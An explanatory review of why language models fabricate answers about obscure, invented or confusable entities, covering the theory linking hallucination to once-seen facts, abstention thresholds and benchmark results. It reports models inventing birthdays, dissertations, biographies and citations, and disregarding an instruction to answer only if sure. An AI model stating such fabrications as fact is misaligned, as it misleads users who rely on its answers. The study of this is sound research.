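# Abstention and hallucination detection for questions about unfamiliar people and things

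## Why models make up answers about people and things they do not know

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. People use these models to answer questions, many of which are about a particular entity (a person, place, organisation, work, event or named concept). When the model lacks the fact needed to answer, it can respond that it lacks the fact, or a system built around it can look the fact up. Often neither happens, and the model produces an answer that only sounds right. Researchers usually call this hallucination.

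In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. The instruction had no visible effect, though a detector could use the disagreement between the dates as a clue.

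### Kinds of unfamiliar entity

A model may not know an answer in several different situations, which call for different remedies. A *familiar* entity is one the model can recall facts about, such as Einstein, whose birthday models seldom get wrong. An *obscure* entity is real but rare in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking three systems in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context.

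Any detail a model gives about an *invented* entity is false, because the entity does not exist. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from nonexistent concepts, models respond to these much as they do to rare real ones, where fabrication is already concentrated. This similarity lets testers use invented entities, which they can write in any number without checking obscure facts. It also makes it harder to tell from a model's behaviour alone whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a real person.

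A model may also confuse a real person with someone better known who has the same name. Asked about a village doctor, it may give the birthday of a footballer, and knowing more about the footballer would not prevent the error. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether models can tell if two mentions in sources on the Mongol world refer to the same person. On seven items chosen in advance because the names were misleadingly similar, every generative model scored zero when given only the names. The sample is small, but comparing spellings can never distinguish two people with the same name. The system needs dates, kinship or political setting, or it needs to ask which person the user means.

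Finally, a model may have plenty of information about an entity and still lack a particular fact. Kalai and colleagues also asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each produced a plausible computer science title. They placed the degree at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007, respectively. None gave the correct title or year. A rule that lets a model answer whenever the name is familiar would not prevent this kind of error.

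### Terms, and ten questions

A *fabrication* is a specific false claim stated as fact, including any answer that treats an invented entity as real. *Abstention* means declining to give the requested fact, for example by saying "I don't know". The word *hallucination* is used more loosely, which makes results hard to compare. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent hallucination papers define the term as a confident incorrect response. It also re-evaluated 14 detection methods on two models and found that they mostly gave higher scores to expressions of uncertainty than to confident errors. Such detectors are much better at flagging answers like "I don't know" than fabrications such as a made-up birthday.

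A system that can abstain drafts an answer and computes a *confidence score* for it, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The system shows the answer if its probability of being right is above a *threshold* and abstains if it is below. Here are ten made-up questions with a threshold of 0.7.

| Question | What it concerns | Draft answer | Confidence | Result |
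|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar entity | right | 0.98 | shown |
| 2 | Familiar entity | right | 0.95 | shown |
| 3 | Familiar entity | right | 0.92 | shown |
| 4 | Person with a better-known namesake | wrong | 0.85 | shown |
| 5 | Obscure entity | right | 0.80 | shown |
| 6 | Invented entity | wrong | 0.75 | shown |
| 7 | Obscure entity | right | 0.60 | withheld |
| 8 | Familiar entity, unknown fact | wrong | 0.50 | withheld |
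| 9 | Obscure entity | wrong | 0.30 | withheld |
| 10 | Invented entity | wrong | 0.20 | withheld |

The system shows six answers out of ten, so its *coverage*, the share of questions that receive an answer, is 60%. Two of the six are wrong, so the *selective risk*, the share of shown answers that are wrong, is 33%. Questions 4 and 6 are *missed fabrications*, fabricated answers that the user sees without a flag. Question 7 is a *false alarm*, a correct answer that the system withholds or flags as fabricated. A threshold of 0.9 removes both missed fabrications but makes question 5 a second false alarm and lowers coverage to 30%.

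*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the correct answer scores higher in 22 of them, the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence should be right. The ten confidences average about 0.69 but only half the answers are right, so these scores seem too high, though ten questions are weak evidence. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC. A well-calibrated model can also still fabricate often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong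 and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

### How error-free text still leads to fabrication

Kalai and colleagues argue that models can make up answers even when their training text contains no errors. Real web text does contain errors, and models also repeat those.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model to give more probability to the words that actually came next in the text. The product of these word probabilities is the probability of a whole statement. The text has no statements labelled "false", so the model has only examples of what people do write. These examples are enough for it to learn spelling, which follows consistent patterns, but not arbitrary facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm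 can work out a birthday from a photograph.

A model can state a birthday for a person whose birthday appears nowhere in its training text. It was trained on thousands of sentences in which a name is followed by "was born on" and a date, so it has learned the form. Nothing in the text favours one date over another for this person, so the best fit spreads the probability evenly over the year. A sentence sampled from that distribution names a single date, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

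A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no false claims, and neither does one that only recites its training documents. But pretraining rewards models for fitting the distribution of text, and both of these models fit it badly.

Kalai and colleagues turn the intuition into a theorem by comparing two tasks: producing valid statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. For the judging task, half the test statements come from the training distribution and half come at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

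(rate of false output) ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of two arises because a false statement that the model places above the cut adds more than twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misjudgement rate. The judging task draws half its test from |E| equally likely false statements, so misjudging one adds 1/(2|E|) to the misjudgement rate. When the model generates text, it produces that statement with probability above 1/|E|.

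Valid statements that fall below the cut make up some share b of the training text, and they add b/2 to the misjudgements. A calibrated model also puts about b of its own output below the cut. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the cut has probability at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must therefore be false, so the false output is again about twice these misjudgements.

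The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of training text above the cut and the share of the model's own output above it. This is like checking whether rain was as frequent as a weather forecaster predicted, counting only the days when the forecast exceeded some level. Pretraining should keep δ small. If the gap were large, multiplying every probability above the cut by one constant, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1, would improve the fit, and training should already have made such a simple improvement.

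### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues study how often a model will misjudge statements about arbitrary facts. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possibilities and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Their key quantity is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once.

This share matters because of an estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the total probability of things not yet seen in a sample as the fraction of the sample made up of things seen exactly once. For example, a naturalist who has caught many species only once should expect the next catch to be a new species fairly often. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the text, then many birthdays that people could ask about never appear in it.

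For those missing questions the model has no way to do better than chance. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes the point with a neat trick: since the unseen answers had no influence on training, one may imagine that somebody draws them by lot after training has finished. A judge then does no better than a coin toss on them, and misjudges about half. The factor of two turns this half back into the whole. With N training examples and a singleton rate s, the result is that with probability at least 99%

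(rate of false output) ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should therefore fabricate at least about 20% of birthdays. The guaranteed minimum gets close to 20% only with a lot of data. Assuming perfect calibration, it is 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound then sets no minimum error rate, which is consistent with how rarely models get capitals wrong.

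A better proof could not raise the lower bound on the error rate by much, because the supplement also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate. This model memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. The construction also suggests why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. The model learns how often people abstain on a question, which need not match how often the model lacks the answer. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of both results, without prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

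Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts recur. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The 50% figure is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration from the share of facts seen once, and miscalibration also rose.

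They then used miscalibration to reduce hallucination. They fine-tuned a small language model (T5-Small) on synthetic biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40% in biographies that the model wrote without a prompt, where it could drift towards people it had learned well. The gain is less useful for question answering, because a user who asks about an obscure person has already chosen the subject. When Miao and Kearns prompted the model for a particular person's details, the error rate settled near its earlier level, while ordinary training kept lowering it slowly.

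### How far the result reaches

This simplified setting assumes that each fact has one wording and that training examples look like the questions users later ask. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. A more important restriction is that the facts must be arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the publication year of *The Shining*, which a model can know only from having read it, and the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which it can work out by rule. Many questions about entities lie in between, since a name or a profession makes some answers more likely than others. Informed guesses can still produce fabrications. According to Uzunoglu and colleagues, if each unseen candidate has a one-half probability of being true, a model can expect one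 fabrication for every true statement it gains.

Hallucination has causes other than rarity. Publications tend to appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Yet made-up references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store titles less reliably than a database would. This seems plausible, and it means that we cannot estimate a model's error rate from the frequency of facts alone.

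The bound applies to pretrained models whose probabilities for generating text are calibrated, but the products people use have been trained further. That training can teach a model to abstain, though developers often score models on accuracy alone, which rewards a guess over "I don't know". A model that shifted probability from random dates to "I don't know" would lose this kind of calibration, which would be an improvement. Its confidence scores could still be calibrated in the sense needed for setting a threshold, so that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

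Giving up calibration of the text probabilities does not solve the problem by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the original framework of Kalai and Vempala to show that a model which asserts statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not, and that more training data alone does not remove this. This framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so the result is again about arbitrary facts. A model can reduce such errors by asserting these facts only when it has support for them. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never fabricate. It would also leave most questions unanswered, so the difficulty is avoiding fabrication without losing too many good answers.

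How much a system for abstaining must correct depends on how the model responds to obscure and invented entities before it is trained to abstain. The system needs a confidence score, which can come from the model's answers, for instance by checking whether repeated attempts agree, or from signals inside the model that mark a name as known or unknown. A calibration step converts the score into a probability that the answer is right, and the system abstains if that probability is below a threshold. Training can build some of this decision into the model itself. When the model lacks the knowledge to answer, the system can check names and claims against outside sources.

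## What models do when asked about obscure and invented entities

The models in this section have no detector or threshold attached, though their developers have already given them some training in when to decline. The simplest tests use invented entities, because a tester only has to judge whether the response treats the entity as real.

### Asking about things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* contains 62,411 invented concepts, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are names of things such as festivals, elections, conferences and natural disasters. To make a term, the researchers replaced half the words of a real term with other real words or with blends of two words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make a name, they found short phrases that recur in real names and attached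 a rarer word or phrase. The results include "Battle for Wagner" for a battle and "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference.

The researchers then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They discarded any that appeared even once, in any of four capitalisation styles. This filter is strict, but it cannot prove that something does not exist, because Dolma's text ends in 2023 and may lack things that only a few local sources mention.

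An invented phrase can also have a fairly clear meaning. A doctor who had never seen the term "levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented medical terms, would probably take it to mean a skin reaction to the drug levamisole. The scoring therefore counts a response as an abstention if it offers such a reading as a guess, and as a fabrication if it presents the reading as an established diagnosis.

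The researchers asked each model whether the concept exists, what it means, and when and where it arose. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained. On a sample of 120 responses, its verdicts matched those of human annotators about as well as the annotators' verdicts matched one another.

Six open models answered questions about the full set. All are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On average, they treated 16.2% of the concepts as real when asked whether they exist, and 33.4% when asked what they mean. The second question assumes that the concept exists, and the answers often make the same assumption.

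Fabrication rates varied far more between models than between questions. Over all four questions, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated 7.3% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1%, compared with 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table gives fabrication rates for some of these models and others on a subset of 1,200 invented names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
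|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 34 | 37 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |

An easy safeguard would be to ask the model whether a thing exists before asking anything else about it. This could remove most fabrications for GPT-OSS 20B, which accepts 5% of the names as real when asked directly but supplies a place for 80%. It would probably help much less with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google, which accepts 29% of the names when asked directly. Gemini accepts only 3% of the invented technical terms when asked directly, yet supplies a meaning for 35% of them, so whether the safeguard works may also depend on the kind of entity.

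Larger models did not always fabricate less. Averaged over the four questions about names, the fabrication rate in the Qwen 3 family fell from 27% for the smallest model (1.7B) to 10% at 14B, then returned to 27% at 32B. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 5% at 8B to 21% at 70B. Two families are weak evidence for a general effect of size, because models in a family can also differ in their training. But the results show that when one model is cautious, a larger model in the same family may not be.

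Models that write out their reasoning before answering also fabricated often. DeepSeek-R1 32B did so 67% of the time when asked what the invented names referred to. This fits with AbstentionBench, a test of unanswerable questions on which reasoning training made models abstain less. But long reasoning is unlikely to be the whole cause, because GPT-OSS 20B's fabrication rate on the "where" questions fell from 80% to 68% when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to medium. These figures exclude runs in which the model reached its length limit before answering.

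An abstention can contain a fabrication if the model says it has not heard of a concept and then gives false details about a similar one. The researchers read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related concepts. Of those 23, 11 (17.2% of the 64) made at least one false claim. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. If 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions contained a false claim, about 23% of its responses would contain a fabrication, instead of the 7.3% that the automatic judge found.

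These results are little evidence of how models handle questions about people. The researchers took names of places and creative works from the question set PopQA but removed names of people for privacy, and none of their other sources is a list of people. Nearly half of the concepts are medical terms. Most of the models are small, and the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025.

### Whether invented entities can stand in for obscure ones

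*PhantomBench* compares invented entities with rare concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. The claim that models treat invented entities much as they treat rare real ones is based on this comparison.

The comparison covers eight models, four types of question and two sets of concepts (terms and names), for a total of 64 combinations. Across these, the abstention rate on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate on rare concepts, but only 0.322 with the rate on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for instance by expressing doubt or asking for context. With common concepts, they more often said that the question did not apply, for example because a term has no particular date.

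Two rates can be strongly correlated without being equal. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented names, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of obscure ones. The correlation is 1, yet every model answers 30 percentage points more often when the name is obscure. The observed correlation is also only 0.755, so a straight line through the 64 points would account for about 57% of the variation in abstention on rare concepts.

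Fabrication rates are also harder to infer from abstention rates when concepts are rare, because any answer about an invented concept is a fabrication, while an answer about a rare one may be right. Two models with the same abstention rate on rare concepts can therefore have very different fabrication rates, depending on how much they know.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares the two more directly. Of its 350 short questions, 200 paired invented items with niche ones in art and research. The niche items were works that lesser-known artists had shown in local galleries, and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Both kinds of question followed the same templates. One asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, who does not exist. The models tended to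 abstain on the invented items and to give false answers about the niche ones.

Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item has left no consistent trace in the training text, while a niche item has left a few traces, enough to lead the model to attempt an answer but not enough for it to get the answer right. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment did not examine the training text, but it fits with the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Another possible explanation is that some invented items are easy to spot, such as a mountain called "Everbriar", which sounds like something from a fantasy novel.

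The two findings are compatible. A model that is cautious about invented names may well be more cautious than other models about obscure ones, yet still fabricate more about obscure names than invented ones. Fan and colleagues also tested stronger models, which may be better at recognising that a name is unknown. Invented names seem useful for comparing models or prompts, but they are less suitable for estimating how often users will see fabrications about obscure people. Judging by the evidence from art and research, that estimate would probably be too low.

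GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with its reasoning mode on than with it off, especially on niche items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning on.

### Detailed answers with citations

A model has more chances to fabricate in a long answer than in a short one. Fan and colleagues' main benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks follow-up questions, for three rounds in total, and the model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims.

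An automatic judge extracts claims from the answers, finds the cited source and reads its full text where it can. It checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim, and a claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, where citations are uncommon, the judge instead looks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist, and marks the whole response as wrong if it finds one. Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators on more than 120 claims about research papers. It agreed with their consensus on whether the source existed 97% of the time, and on whether it supported the claim 88% of the time.

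They tested two models both with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of claims (or responses, for programming) that failed.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
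| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average failure rate, but almost a third of its output still failed the test. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases with search than without it, as did Claude Opus 4.5 on programming.

On the research questions, search mostly stopped the models from citing nonexistent papers or getting a paper's details wrong. The share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Search was less effective at making the claims match the papers. With search on, 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's were still not supported by the source cited. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

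These percentages are not rates of fabrication as defined here, because a true claim can still fail if the model cited the wrong source or one that supports only part of the claim. The questions also invite specialised detail, and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The figures do show that correctly naming a real paper is much easier than correctly describing its contents.

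Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. In the research questions, 4% to 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues think models condition on their own earlier mistakes, which are part of the input for the next answer. A detector that checks only the latest answer may therefore catch an error too late.

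### Biographies of a real person

A biography of a little-known person is hard to check unless that person checks it. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested models from several companies with the question "biography of Martin Monperrus". Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, counted the false statements about himself and ranked 33 models.

Thirteen of the models made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but also older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini. Grok 4 made nine errors and GPT-OSS 20B made at least ten. Newer versions did not always do better. GPT-5.1 made two errors and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the earlier GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

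Many of the errors were close to the truth. Monperrus received his doctorate in 2008, but several models said 2007 or 2009. His dissertation was about model-driven software engineering, but models said it was about debugging, program analysis or genetic algorithms. Others made up names for his research group, added postdoctoral positions at universities where he never held one, or credited him with awards he hadn't won. This looks like the pattern Fan and colleagues describe for niche items. The models had enough information to place him in the right profession, and filled in the rest with details typical of it. Readers are unlikely to notice such errors because the details are plausible for someone in his field.

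The error counts are a rough guide at best, since they come from one response per model about one person. Response length also affects them, because a short biography contains fewer claims that could be wrong. GPT-OSS 20B made the most errors in the longest response, which was eight times the length of the shortest, an error-free one from GPT-5 nano. The benchmark does not score how much true information a response contains, so a model that declined to answer would tie for first place.

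Monperrus is a researcher with publications and software, so he has probably left more text online than most people, though he considers himself representative of average individuals. He also has no known namesakes, so the test doesn't cover cases where a model confuses people who share a name.

Monperrus also tried to automate the counting. He gave other models a list of all the false statements he had found and asked which ones appeared in each biography. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, found 88% of the errors with almost no false reports. However, a judge that relies on such a list cannot find fabrications that nobody has already identified.

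### Declining questions that have answers

A low fabrication rate means little without a measure of how often the model also declines to answer questions about real things. In *PhantomBench*, the three models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more than the others on common real ones. Llama 3.1 8B did best of the three on invented concepts.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia articles, which nearly all large models have presumably read in training. The model declined 83% of the questions and answered 9% correctly. Its good result on invented concepts seems to owe a lot to a general habit of declining. Even with this much caution, 48% of the answers it did give were wrong.

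Bang and colleagues also test models on entities that do not exist. Some of the names mix real names of animals, plants or medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". A language model makes up others, which are plausible names for things such as businesses and brands. The software produces a new set for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on the test. The score is the share of these entities that a model provides information about.

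Two Llama models show the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and giving correct ones. On the mixed names, Llama 3.1 405B provided information in about 11% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in about 67%. On the Wikipedia questions, the 405B model declined 57% and the 70B model 20%. The 70B model answered 40% of all the questions correctly and about 40% wrongly, while the 405B model answered 32% correctly and about 12% wrongly. Half of the answers the 70B model gave were wrong, compared with 27% for the 405B model.

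The 57% and 83% are upper limits on the rate of false refusals, because Bang and colleagues count every refusal to answer a Wikipedia question as false, on the grounds that the model saw the answer in training. A model can see a fact once in training without retaining it, and in that case declining is the right response.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using randomly chosen entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The model has to write about 200 words on each entity, covering three given details such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. An automatic filter first sorts the responses into abstentions, responses that match the entity's Wikipedia description, and responses that don't. The test exposes both kinds of mistake because it mixes well-known and obscure entities, unlike a test built from invented names.

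Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the description for 38.80% of the entities. Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and described the wrong thing for 58.67%, while Llama abstained on 31.2% and described the wrong thing for 30.00%. Of the answers they gave, 60% of Gemma's and 44% of Llama's failed to match. Llama is therefore better for a user who would rather have no biography than a wrong one.

Robertson and colleagues treat the two models as having equal breadth of knowledge. This is a reasonable approximation, but Llama might have described some of the entities correctly if it had not abstained, in which case its knowledge is broader than Gemma's. The filter also agrees with human judgement only about 79% of the time.

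Among the stronger models, GPT-5 Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%. When GPT-5 Mini did answer, it described the wrong thing 7.7% of the time. The full GPT-5 had nearly the same error rate, 8.2%, but declined only 10% of the questions. A smaller model may match the error rate of a larger one by abstaining more often, but this makes it much less useful.

A model that abstains often can still have a high error rate. GPT-OSS 20B declined 56% of the questions, more than any other model in the test, yet half of the answers it did give failed to match. The error rate depends on whether the model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

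The benchmark then checks the three requested details in the responses that passed the filter. Even among the larger commercial models, about 40% of these responses had exactly one detail wrong or missing. This supports the earlier point that recognising an entity is not enough. But omitted details count as errors, so the share with an actual fabrication must be lower.

### The newest models, and a misleading rate

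The models in the tests above date from 2025 or earlier. Figures for the models available in October 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Some questions are about particular entities, such as which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, and others are about general facts, such as how much energy a ton of coal coke contains. The benchmark has no separate category for invented entities.

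The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) presented in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions. A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). Three measures follow:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer lowers the net score as much as a correct one raises it, so a guess is worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have put it in fourth place out of 36 in November 2025, because only three models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones.

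The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model answers correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining or answering partially. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting has the best accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference implies that it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly and abstains or is partially correct on the remaining 10%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22 / (22 + 10), or about 69%.

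The 69% means that when the model does not have the correct answer, it gives a wrong one about two times in three. Leaving aside partially correct answers, the model answers 90 of every hundred questions and gets 22 of them wrong, so its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is about 24%.

A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. On the original question set, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (26% of the remaining 84%), and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 also answered about 22% of questions wrongly on the newer set, though the two sets differ because the revision removed questions that had become too easy. The hallucination rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but not how often it lacks the answer,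 which a user also needs to know.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. It gives roughly 9 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so it must leave about half of the questions unanswered or partly answered.

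Part of this restraint comes from the prompt. The original benchmark, which gave models no access to search, instructed them to answer only if they were confident and stated that abstaining was better than being wrong. Chat users rarely include such an instruction, so the same models may guess more often in ordinary use.

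## Confidence scores taken from the model's answers

The simplest confidence scores use only the text a model produces, or the probabilities it assigns to the words in that text. They need no extra training, and some work with commercial models that return only text. They are useful only if made-up answers look different from learned ones, which is usually true for birthdays but often not for nationalities.

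### The probability of the answer's words

One score is the probability of the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The model computes these token probabilities anyway, but others can use them only if the company running the model releases them. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could not obtain them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

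Suppose a model names a university, and the probabilities of "Carnegie", "Mellon" and "University" are 0.30, 0.99 and 0.98. The product is 0.29. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take an average instead. Zong and colleagues use the geometric mean, which is 0.66 in this example. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, use the ordinary mean, which is 0.76. Both averages are much higher than 0.30 because they include two words that follow almost automatically, though nearly all the doubt about which university it was falls on the first word.

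Wording also affects the score. Suppose a model has learned that someone's birthday is 5 March but is equally likely to write "5 March" or "March 5", so whichever it writes has a probability of about 0.5. A model that always puts the day first but is guessing between 5 March and 9 June also gives its answer a probability of about 0.5. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the likelihood of a sequence does not separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the fact.

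How well the confidence score works for an unfamiliar person depends on how many answers seem plausible. If a model is asked for a date, such as a birthday, and spreads its probability evenly over the year, each date gets a probability of about 0.003, which is easy to flag. Questions about birthplace or nationality have a few common answers, and the model can put a lot of probability on one of them without knowing anything about the person.

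Ni and colleagues found this pattern when they asked models for the birthplaces of basketball players. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) got a birthplace wrong, it tended to name one of a limited set of cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. The median wrong city had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the median correct one. Fame does not explain every error, though, because when they asked who directed a film, the median wrong director had pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the right one.

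Across six models and three sets of questions (the third was about who performed a song), the average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765. Some of that probably comes from using the ordinary mean. But confidence also depended on which wrong answer the model gave. In the song questions, ChatGPT's confidence in a wrong performer rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the performer and the song (rank correlation 0.66). The other models had weaker correlations, between 0.14 and 0.46. So a name that often appears near the entity, such as a film's producer in a question about its director, can get a high score from the association alone. The effect mostly disappeared in the basketball questions, probably because few articles mention both a player and his birthplace.

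*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar result from a multiple-choice test. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however well known the chosen name was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. The size of that fall depends on how often a famous name is the right answer in the test, which may not match real use. Still, a good confidence score would have fallen with accuracy. When the right option was "None of the above", the models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

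### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score called P(True) in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model receives the question together with its own answer, and the prompt asks whether the answer is true or false. The score comes from the logits, the numbers that the network gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If the logit of "True" is a and the logit of "False" is b, then

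P(True) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The score is the logistic function of the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". Logits of 3 and 1 give 0.88, and equal logits give 0.5. The formula leaves out every other token, so a model whose most likely reply was "Unknown" still gets a score based only on those two.

P(True) needs one extra pass through the model, which is short because the model produces only one token. If the logits are not available, a tester can ask the same question several times and count how often the reply is "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes both versions. Counting takes more compute and gives a coarser score, since ten replies allow only eleven values.

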